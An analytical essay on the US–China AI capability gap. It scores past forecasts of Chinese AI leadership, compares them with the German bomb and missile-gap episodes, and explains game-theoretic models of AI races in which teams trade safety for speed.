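By late November the mood had reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a gap of up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. Descriptions of the gap had gone from "erased" to nine months in 19 weeks. If K3 was already about five months behind in July and no Chinese company had since released anything better, the gap would have reached nine months by late November simply because time had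 passed. Chinese companies did release new models in that time, but in September Artificial Analysis still ranked K3 among the two best open-weight models.

### What public scores leave out

Leaderboards cover only the models that companies let others use. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before it released a model of that class to the public. K3 did not match Mythos Preview in July. Counting from February would put K3 at least 4.7 months behind, although the February version may not have been the finished one. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety tests before release, which would make public scores understate the American lead by perhaps a month.

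Companies can also tune a model to the tests. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested computer security or advanced mathematics, where outsiders later found K3 weakest. Moonshot also ran every test at maximum effort, which let K3 write far more before answering than most users would pay for. None of this is cheating, and K3 needed real ability to produce those results.

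Companies can also tune their models to win votes. Stanford HAI cites 2025 research which found that some companies could test several versions of a model on Arena before choosing one to publish, and that training on Arena-style data raises a model's rank. Artificial Analysis tries to limit the problem with private questions, which now make up 45% of its index. These are harder to game, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

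Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training their models on millions of exchanges with American ones, a practice known as distillation. Dean Ball of OpenAI said distillation could not account for K3's performance, even though that explanation would benefit his employer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed, and thezvi thinks distillation explains part of the performance but nowhere near all of it.

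Distillation does not make a model less capable, so it is no reason to rate K3 lower when judging who leads now. It matters more for a forecast. A company that trains on the leader's answers can follow closely, but it can't learn from them how to do what the leader has not yet done. One of the people thezvi quotes suggested that K3 was weak at computer security because Anthropic's public model refuses many such requests and so leaves little to copy, but nobody has tested this.

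Ranking models by cost can reverse their order by capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, against $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, which scored up to three points higher. But GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and was within one point of Fable, so most of K3's price advantage was over Anthropic, not American companies in general. In September the top two models tied at 53 points, but OpenAI's cost $3.26 per task and Anthropic's cost $7.63. China's cost advantage was clearer among lower-scoring models, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash matched one of OpenAI's smaller models at 42 points for 18% of the cost.

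A country's best single model is also a poor measure of its depth. Gul contrasts America's three champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. Those companies don't affect a measure of who has the most capable system until one of them overtakes the American three, but they make it less likely that one company's failure would remove China from the contest.

### Training compute as a sign of a lead

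Since benchmarks have so many faults, some analysts judge laboratories by their computing power instead, as Andrej Karpathy did in 2018. The obvious measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. Companies rarely publish this number, so outsiders have to estimate it.

Estimates of training compute do not match the order of capability very well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute by these estimates, but it scored 147.4 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 with about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch labels the compute figures for the two American models speculative, and the differences in score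 are within the margin of error, but a ranking by training compute would have put xAI far ahead of the other two companies.

The same figures weaken the common argument that a Chinese laboratory with a fraction of the chips must be far behind. But Kimi K2.5 came out more than six months after Grok 4, so better training methods may account for part of the difference.

Computing power still matters. Companies need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, to do the final training run, and to serve customers. A company's total supply of chips may be a good guide to its prospects over the next few years, even though the compute used to train one model is a poor guide to who is ahead today.

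## Forecasts of whether China would overtake the United States

People who predict whether China will overtake the United States in AI have counted chips, research papers, graduates, internet users and power stations. Many of their forecasts have now reached their target dates. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

### China's plan and Schmidt's summary of it

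In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for AI. Its targets, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), were for China's AI to match advanced levels worldwide by 2020, for "some technologies and applications" to be world-leading by 2025, and for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners admitted that China still lacked high-end chips and major original results in core algorithms.

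The 2025 target was easier than it sounds. The planners wrote that China already led the world in speech and image recognition, so by their own account some Chinese technologies had met the standard eight years early.

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, made the plan sound much bolder by omitting the word "some" when he summarised it that November at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said the plan was for China to catch up by 2020, "be better than us" by 2025, and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The news site Defense One then presented his summary of a Chinese target as his own prediction in its headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

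Schmidt made his own prediction, which is rarely quoted, later in the same talk, when an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant for five years. He gave no probability. He assumed that the American lead would last about that long and that the two countries would then "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. The five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. China had not caught up, as Schmidt thought it might, but he was right that it would not be ahead.

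### Counting data, papers and people

Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who ran an investment fund in Beijing, made the best-known forecast of a Chinese victory. In September 2018 he told a conference in San Francisco that China would take the lead in five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). In his book *AI Superpowers*, published that month, he predicted only a slight lead. At a talk in New York he said that China could pass the United States in business AI in as little as two years, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*.

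Lee's argument depended on his view that AI had moved from discovery to implementation. In *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) wrote that the field had seen only one true breakthrough in 60 years, deep learning. Companies now needed competent engineers, determined entrepreneurs and a great deal of data, and no longer depended on genius. A review of the book in Fortune (2018) noted that China had more than 800 million internet users, who did more of their daily business by phone than Americans did. Lee accepted that the United States was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research but, according to Xing (2018) in *A tale of two tech giants*, he thought this lead gave the country little advantage because academics publish their results.

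Six months before Lee's book came out, Jeffrey Ding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) estimated each country's share of the world's capacity in hardware, data, research and commercial activity, then combined the shares into an index out of 100. The United States scored 33 and China 17, with China ahead only in data. To test the argument that data mattered most, Ding calculated that it would need more than four times the weight of each of the other three drivers for the two countries to tie. He called the index a first-cut estimate, and its inputs were rough proxies.

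Cady and Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, analysed more than two million papers in 2019 for *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. They wrote that if trends continued, China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers that year, in the top tenth in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025. In 2018, China's share of the top tenth was 26.5% and America's was 29%, according to Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*. Lee thought the forecast dates were too early.

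Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison collected far more indicators for a 2020 Belfer Center essay, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*. They wrote that China was on course to overtake the United States within a decade. WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service, had 900 million users in China, compared with 22 million for Apple Pay in the United States. China produced almost three times as many computer science graduates as the United States and filed 2.5 times as many AI patents in 2018. Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to stay ahead in advanced chips for the next ten years but did not think this would decide which country led, because in AI "brain power matters more than computing power".

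Their essay also contains a conditional forecast that has held up much better. They wrote that China would have the advantage if the 2020s were a decade of implementation, and that the United States would have it if the big advances came from new breakthroughs.

### From "already over" to "an eternity" ahead

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years and that it was already a done deal. Insurance Journal (2021) reported the story as news that China had won. Only Chaillan's claim about the present can be checked, because the other concerns 2036 to 2041.

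After ChatGPT's release, opinion shifted in favor of the United States. In October 2023 Schmidt said that China was "a couple years behind" and short of both advanced chips and Chinese-language training data, although The Harvard Gazette (2023) also quotes him predicting that China would eventually win. In May 2024 he put the American lead at two or three years, "which in my world is an eternity", according to Analytics India Magazine. But ITIF (2024), an American technology policy think tank, judged China to be "neck and neck" with the United States in generative AI, which produces text and images.

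Six months after calling the American lead an eternity, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind (Mao and Patel, 2024). In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind, and that new Chinese language models, including Alibaba's Qwen, had changed his mind. Few people in this record have admitted an error so plainly, though he went from overstating the American lead to denying it.

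The Wire China also underestimated China's progress. In early 2025 it published a profile of Lee that described the country's progress in generative AI as notably underwhelming and quoted a New York University professor who called the forecast of Chinese leadership "premature". The professor was right that China was not leading, but at almost the same time DeepSeek released R1, which nearly closed the gap with the United States on Arena.

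### The forecasts scored

The table gives a due date for each forecast. Where somebody was describing the present, the claim was due when they made it.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council | China in step with advanced levels worldwide | 2020 | Missed in language models, where OpenAI's GPT-3 led |
| July 2017 | China's State Council | Some Chinese technologies world-leading | 2025 | Met, but the test was easy |
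| Nov 2017 | Schmidt | Countries possibly level, China not ahead | Nov 2022 | Too early on parity, right that China would not lead |
| March 2018 | Ding | China about half as capable as the US | At once | Right about who led |
| 2018 | Lee | China could lead in business AI | 2020 | No sign that it did |
| Sept 2018 | Lee | China takes the lead | Sept 2023 | Wrong |
| 2019 | Cady and Etzioni | China leads in the most-cited 1% of papers | 2025 | Unclear. By 2024 China published most, but its papers had fewer citations |
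| 2020 | Allison and Schmidt | China on course to overtake | 2030 | Open |
| Oct 2021 | Chaillan | China has already won | At once | Wrong |
| Oct 2023 | Schmidt | China a couple of years behind | At once | Gap probably too long |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | US two or three years ahead | At once | Gap too long |
| 2024 | ITIF | Neck and neck in generative AI | At once | Slightly generous to China |
| Nov 2024 | Schmidt | US falling behind | At once | Wrong about who led, right that the gap was closing |

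None of these people gave a probability that could be scored. If leading means having the best models overall, someone who always predicted that the United States would stay ahead would have been right each time a forecast's date arrived. But this rule would not have predicted how small the gap would become.

Lee's recent estimates are much closer to the measurements. In 2026 he said that the gap had fallen from three or four years to about six months, which agrees well with the four to six months that the broadest measures supported in July. The longer figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's average since 2023, unless he meant an earlier period. It also fits poorly with his earlier forecast that China would be ahead by 2023.

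China was already behind when American export controls began in October 2022, and GPT-3 was more than two years old. The controls may well explain why China has not caught up since 2023, but they can't explain its earlier lag. Nobody in 2018 could have known that Washington would cut off China's supply of the best chips, but the failed forecasts had little or no time left when it did. Lee's two-year date had passed, Schmidt's five years had a month left, and Lee's main forecast had less than a year left.

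### Which inputs tracked the gap

Forecasters who counted papers and graduates mostly expected China to be ahead by now. American companies still lead, although China publishes more AI papers than any other country and trains nearly half of the world's AI talent, according to figures cited by The Wire China. The counts probably did indicate that China would have enough skilled people to follow closely. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, attributed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources, in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Forecasters could have used the number of papers to predict a narrower gap, but not to predict the leader.

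Forecasters made a more serious mistake about data, because the kind that AI developers needed most changed. Lee compared China to Saudi Arabia for its wealth of data, but he had in mind records of what people buy, watch and pay for, which suit a system that recommends products or approves loans. Developers of language models needed huge amounts of good text. By 2023, five years after Lee's comparison, Schmidt was listing data among China's shortages.

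Lee's deeper mistake was thinking that the age of discovery in AI had ended. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, the year before his book, and the discovery that language models improve predictably with size came in 2020. He also thought that general AI would need dozens of big breakthroughs and that no known engineering path led to it. If the field had stayed focused on face recognition, payments and recommendations, his forecast might have been much more accurate. Allison and Schmidt saw that the outcome depended on whether major discoveries were still to come, but they judged this wrongly and wrote that China was on course to overtake the United States.

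Forecasts based on chips were right that the United States would lead. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, compares the largest known American and Chinese training runs of 2025. xAI used an estimated 33 times as many operations to train Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI facilities and equipment that year, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion by one estimate. Another estimate for China was $98 billion, which would lower the ratio of American to Chinese spending from about nine to one to less than four to one.

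But nobody could have worked out from these ratios that the gap would be a matter of months. Luong found that in early 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost a quarter as much to use. Schmidt estimated a gap of two or three years when he was emphasising China's chip shortage, which was about three to five times the average gap that Epoch AI measured. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that by November 2024 he had concluded that the restrictions had "worked for a while" and that Chinese companies had since assembled enough chips.

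Schmidt has repeatedly changed the input he stresses. He emphasized skilled mathematicians and training data in 2017, brain power in 2020, and chips by 2023. In Fortune (2025), he called electricity "AI's natural limit" and said the United States needed another 92 gigawatts, roughly the output of 92 nuclear power stations. He may have been right each time, since a shortage of one input matters only when there is enough of the others, but a forecaster who can choose a new input every two years can explain any result.

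Ding's method held up best. Ding gave four inputs equal weight, which avoided relying on any one of them, and identified hardware and fundamental innovation as China's weak points. But this is only one comparison of two countries. A score of half the American total was consistent with a gap of six months or six years, and if China had pulled ahead, people would now be praising the forecasters who based their predictions on how much data each country had.

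### Do the speakers' interests explain the errors?

Lee had money at stake. His fund invested mostly in Chinese companies, and its own investors included Chinese government bodies, one of which put in about $68 million. A forecast of Chinese leadership made those companies look more valuable, and his forecast erred in China's favor. Chaillan also had a financial interest. Verdict found that he was listed as the founder of a cybersecurity start-up with federal agencies among its customers. The start-up stood to gain if the government believed it was losing to China.

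These examples fit the suspicion that people exaggerate in their own favour, but they are weak evidence for it. An investor in China and a supplier to the American government had very different interests, and both overstated China's position. Of the nine claims in the table that misjudged who led or by how much, seven overstated China's position, so a guess that an interested speaker will do the same will usually be right, whatever the interest is.

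The other two errors were both Schmidt's, which makes him the most useful case. As chair of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, he said in a Hoover Institution interview that America was not yet ready to win. According to Borak, he also asked the government to spend heavily on the US chip industry and warned that China could be a few years from leading the world in key technologies. In May 2024, when he thought the United States was far ahead, he warned that premature regulation could waste its lead. His estimates of the gap moved in both directions, but each time they supported something he wanted from the government, and his interests are a better guide to what he recommended than to how he erred.

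Too few of the speakers here had less at stake to allow a comparison. Ding, an academic, was right about the order, and ITIF was nearly right about generative AI. Some of Lee's remarks, such as those on America's ten-year lead in research and on the Allen Institute's dates, did not help his fund. Checking a speaker's investments before trusting a forecast is reasonable, but the record doesn't justify correcting the forecast by any particular amount.

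### What is still open

Several of the boldest forecasts can't be checked for years. The State Council's final target and Allison and Schmidt's warning are both for 2030. According to the 2021 report on Chaillan, Western intelligence agencies thought China was likely to dominate AI and other emerging technologies within about a decade, or by around 2031. The forecast that can be checked soonest is scaling01's more modest one, that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027.

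Some newer forecasts define leading in a way that would let China lead without ever having the most capable model. Luong argues that cheap, downloadable models will spread through China's factories and robots and produce specialised data that American companies cannot easily get. Lee earlier made the same argument about data from shoppers. In 2025 he said that the Chinese company Unitree was the farthest ahead in affordable humanoid robots, according to VentureBeat.

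Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, think China's economy will hold it back because of weak demand, too much industrial capacity and persistent deflation. They disagree with Luong about whether China's huge manufacturing sector strengthens its AI or is a symptom of a deeper problem. Neither side has named a date or a measure that would settle the disagreement.

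## What past races and formal models show about misjudged leads

Most people who misjudged China's position in AI overestimated it. American scientists and officials had earlier made the same mistake about Germany's atomic bomb program and the Soviet missile force, and both times they built weapons partly because of it. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use these two cases to argue that experts should be slow to believe they are in a race. Declassified records support their account of the missile force, apart from one number.

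### The German bomb

Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and most of the other scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany was already building one. According to Belfield and Ruhl, Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists in the German program expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The United States began its own program, the Manhattan Project, in earnest in 1942, and in 1944 it took 0.4% of the country's GDP.

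Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German program. Even a small chance that Hitler alone would have atomic weapons was a strong reason to act, so a wrong belief about the rival does not prove the decision was wrong.

Continuing the bomb project as the German threat faded is harder to defend. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that some of them remained worried until after the first test. The test came in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Newsweek quoted Einstein in 1947 as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known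 the Germans would fail.

The Manhattan Project also helped a different rival, because Soviet spies stole enough of its secrets to bring the Soviet bomb forward by perhaps a year or two.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. At the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan described the fear that a surprise attack might destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not retaliate. A government commission expected the danger to be greatest around 1961.

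The estimates below come mostly from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a declassified file built around a 1968 paper by Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates. The historian John Prados gave the first estimate and the actual number at the forum.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected | For when |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1957 | One or a few | 1961 |
| December 1957 | 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
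| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | That month |
| Actual number | 4 | 1961 |

The best forecast was the one analysts made before Sputnik. The 1960 estimate, which the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* reproduces in part, was at least 35 times too high. Its range was also too narrow. The heads of the intelligence services disagreed about whether the number would be near the top of the range, but they all thought it was unlikely to exceed 200, and no one seems to have allowed for a number as low as four.

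Belfield and Ruhl, relying on the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, write that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets four missiles. The Soviets did have four, as Day also reports in *Of myths and missiles*, but the September estimate was still several times higher. Prados says no American estimate ever gave the number as four.

The United States was ahead in ICBMs the whole time. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first American ICBM was ready for use in September 1959 and the first Soviet one in January 1960. The Soviets had deployed only two by the end of 1960. In 1961 the United States had about 40, ten times as many as the Soviets.

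### Why the estimates were so high

American analysts knew a good deal about how the Soviet ICBM performed because they could monitor test launches, but they had almost no evidence of how many the Soviets were making. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 admitting that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers. They included numbers because the ICBM was too important to leave out. They had also decided that finding no missile bases did not mean there were none. That was reasonable while spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, but it meant that a failed search did little to lower the estimate.

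For most of the period, analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, and politicians compared this with how many the United States *planned* to build. The Defense Department did not begin to use an estimate of what the Soviets probably would do until January 1960. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence, but their ICBM estimates were more accurate because they started from different assumptions. They did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

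An earlier false alarm should have made the analysts more careful. In the mid-1950s they had predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers by 1961, partly because the Soviets had repeatedly flown the same few aircraft past foreign observers at an air show. When the CIA showed that Soviet factories could not be making that many, analysts decided that the Soviets must be building missiles instead and, as Kaplan points out, kept the predicted number at 500.

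Interests also played a part. The Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile strength, and the Army, which would not, often gave the lowest. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in his campaigns for the Senate and the presidency. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap but could not explain why without revealing his spy planes.

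The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". A Soviet spy at the Pentagon had access to the American estimates, so Khrushchev could learn how well the bluff was working. The historian Tim Naftali, who has studied the Soviet records, told the JFK Library forum that Khrushchev bluffed because he knew he was behind and feared an American attack. Khrushchev did not see that the bluff would lead the Americans to build more missiles.

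### What the Americans built anyway

Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap in 1961, but some officials had changed their minds earlier. Early that February, Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. On 8 February Kennedy said it would be "premature to reach a judgment". Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, calls this a lie. But six days after Kennedy spoke, Kent wrote in a draft note that nobody knew precisely how many ICBMs the Soviets had. Kennedy may have been protecting himself, but his answer matched the official intelligence.

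The United States kept building missiles despite the better information, and had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. By December 1963 the government had approved 950 Minuteman missiles, the main new type. That month the budget director, Kermit Gordon, summarised McNamara's own analysis for President Johnson in a *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. According to the analysis, even with no Minuteman missiles, American forces could under expected conditions inflict the destruction that McNamara's planners thought necessary to deter an attack.

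According to Naftali, Kennedy had asked McNamara why the country needed so many missiles. The answer was political. If the Soviets began a major program tomorrow, the United States might be behind in four years, and nobody wanted to take that risk. The concern had some basis, since American intelligence later estimated that the Soviets would have 205 to 235 ICBM launchers by mid-1964, about 50 times as many as in 1961. But nobody knows how much of that growth was a response to the American program. Kaplan says the American missiles may have spurred the Soviets on, but that others think the Soviets would have built theirs anyway.

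The missile gap began as a wrong assessment of who was ahead and became a forecast that could justify the same spending. Fear of Japan similarly helped DARPA raise money for computing in the 1980s, and the funding also continued after that fear had weakened.

### Rivals that people underestimated

Belfield and Ruhl chose these cases as examples of mistaken races, so we can't use them to estimate how often alarms about rivals are false.

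Sputnik is a counter-example. The American and Soviet governments each knew the other had a satellite program, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and that Eisenhower had put little emphasis on speed. After Sputnik, he prioritized the delayed Vanguard satellite. An American launch failed in December, and the first success came in January 1958, almost four months after Sputnik.

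American analysts underestimated the Soviet space program in the summer of 1957 and overestimated the Soviet missile force by December. Sputnik gave them good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but they also took it as evidence that Soviet factories would soon build hundreds. IBM's admirers made a similar mistake when they took Watson's win on a quiz show as proof that it would succeed in medicine.

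South Africa kept its bomb secret for longer. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and made five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to the country, but other governments did not realise how far the program had gone. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this ignorance helped prevent a regional arms race. South Africa dismantled its weapons in 1990 and 1991, so the secrecy did less harm than it might have.

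### Trading safety for speed

Game theorists use simplified models to study how a false belief about a rival changes the danger, because history alone cannot show this: nobody can rerun the 1950s with better intelligence about the other side. The best-known model for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013).

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score always wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

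A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety *s* equals its lead Δ divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman state this rule without deriving it, but the derivation is short.

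1. The follower starts Δ behind, so it can win only if its own safety is below *s* − Δ.
2. If the follower overtakes, its AI works with a probability just under *s* − Δ. Success is worth 1, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ.
3. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the follower. Staying behind is therefore worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. The follower has no reason to overtake if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ. This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
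5. A leader who wins gets *s*, so it wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

The follower's choice limits how much safety the leader can choose. In equilibrium, the follower's safety level is (1 − *e*) times the leader's, which makes their scores equal. The leader wins ties, but it would lose if it took any more precautions.

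### A leader who misjudges its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model false beliefs, but its rule for choosing a safety level can show their effect. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that a leader has a true lead of 0.4 and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader knows its position, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. It would have won either way, so the extra risk gains it nothing.

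The table extends the example to other beliefs and to a lower level of enmity. The true lead is always 0.4.

| What the leader believes | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.4 (correct) | 60% | 20% |
| Ahead by 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| Level | 100% | 100% |
| Behind by 0.4 | 100% | 60% |

When enmity is lower, a leader that thinks it is far behind takes fewer risks than one that thinks the race is close, because it would rather let a careful rival win than take risks to catch up. When enmity is at its maximum, it drops all precautions because it has nothing to lose. The table's bottom row, under high enmity, most closely matches the situation of the Americans in 1960, who were ahead but expected to fall far behind a bitter enemy.

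A leader can also overestimate its lead. Suppose the true lead is 0.1 and enmity is 1, but the leader believes it is ahead by 0.4 and so chooses a safety level of 0.4. A follower who knows the true lead and anticipates this choice can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster about 70%. If the leader had known its real position, the chance would have been 90%. Overconfidence makes the world safer in this example, but the leader loses the race. A government that fears losing more than it fears an accident will therefore tend to prefer overestimating its rival.

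### When knowing more is dangerous

The surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that accurate information can raise the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare three situations: no team knows anyone's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, so a larger µ means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less. These are the chances of disaster for two teams, worked out from the paper's rules:

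| Case | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Each team then has an even chance of winning and does not know whether it needs to cut corners. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, even two very capable teams will cut corners if they find they are closely matched.

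Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman themselves point out that the second case in the table is an exception. When enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for all the teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought it unrealistic that the team with the highest score always wins, so they added luck. In their model, a team whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. The same kind of curve converts a difference in Arena scores into a chance of winning a vote. If *m* is 0, the winner is random. If *m* is 6, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

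With this change, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. For the enmity and range of capabilities in their main example, the order switches at about *m* = 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners gives a team less advantage, and two closely matched teams that know each other's strength become much more careful. Teams that know only their own strength become less careful than that, because the weak ones still have reason to gamble. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

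Emery-Xu and colleagues use history to illustrate these results. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Physicists could not tell whether extra effort would bring a bomb closer, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range was much narrower, the race looked more decisive, and the United States spent heavily and pressed ahead despite Teller's fears. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the missile gap as a case of private information, in which the Americans believed they were weak and so took risks. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up if it had credibly revealed its real strength.

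These examples show that the model can describe past races, but they do not test it. Nobody can measure *m*, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident people sounded. They also class South Africa's program as a race with a small gap between rivals, which is hard to accept if the leaders were the superpowers. The Americans responded to the missile gap mainly by buying more weapons, which is not the same as skipping precautions on a new technology.

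The end of the missile gap also suggests that the truth about who is ahead can be dangerous for a reason that neither model includes. In 1961 Kennedy's government announced that it knew the United States was ahead. Naftali believes that Khrushchev, no longer able to bluff, became more aggressive around the world to deter an American attack, and that this led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

### The assumptions behind the results

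Both models depend on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. If precautions also made a system more useful, or took little time, a narrow lead would be much less dangerous. The models also assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and at least as bad as the worst outcome of losing. A team that expected to escape the harm would take more risks than the formulas predict.

In the basic version of each model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a follower who wrongly thinks it is close does no harm as long as it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a version where the loser's tests can cause a disaster. The risk is higher in that version, partly because each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Either team can then do harm by wrongly thinking the race is close.

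All information in these models is true, so a team may be uncertain but is never wrong about the odds. The result that openness can raise risk therefore doesn't justify exaggeration, and it applies little to cases like the missile gap, in which people were confident in estimates that were far too high.

The effect of a lead also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a less capable follower does not use a risky technology before catching up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a related result, that a wider gap lowers the risk between moderate rivals but raises it between bitter ones. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a wider known gap always makes the winner safer.

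The most important assumption may be that each team chooses only once and cannot respond to its rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when that risk is low, but hold back when it is high, even without an agreement, because neither wants to lose its future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

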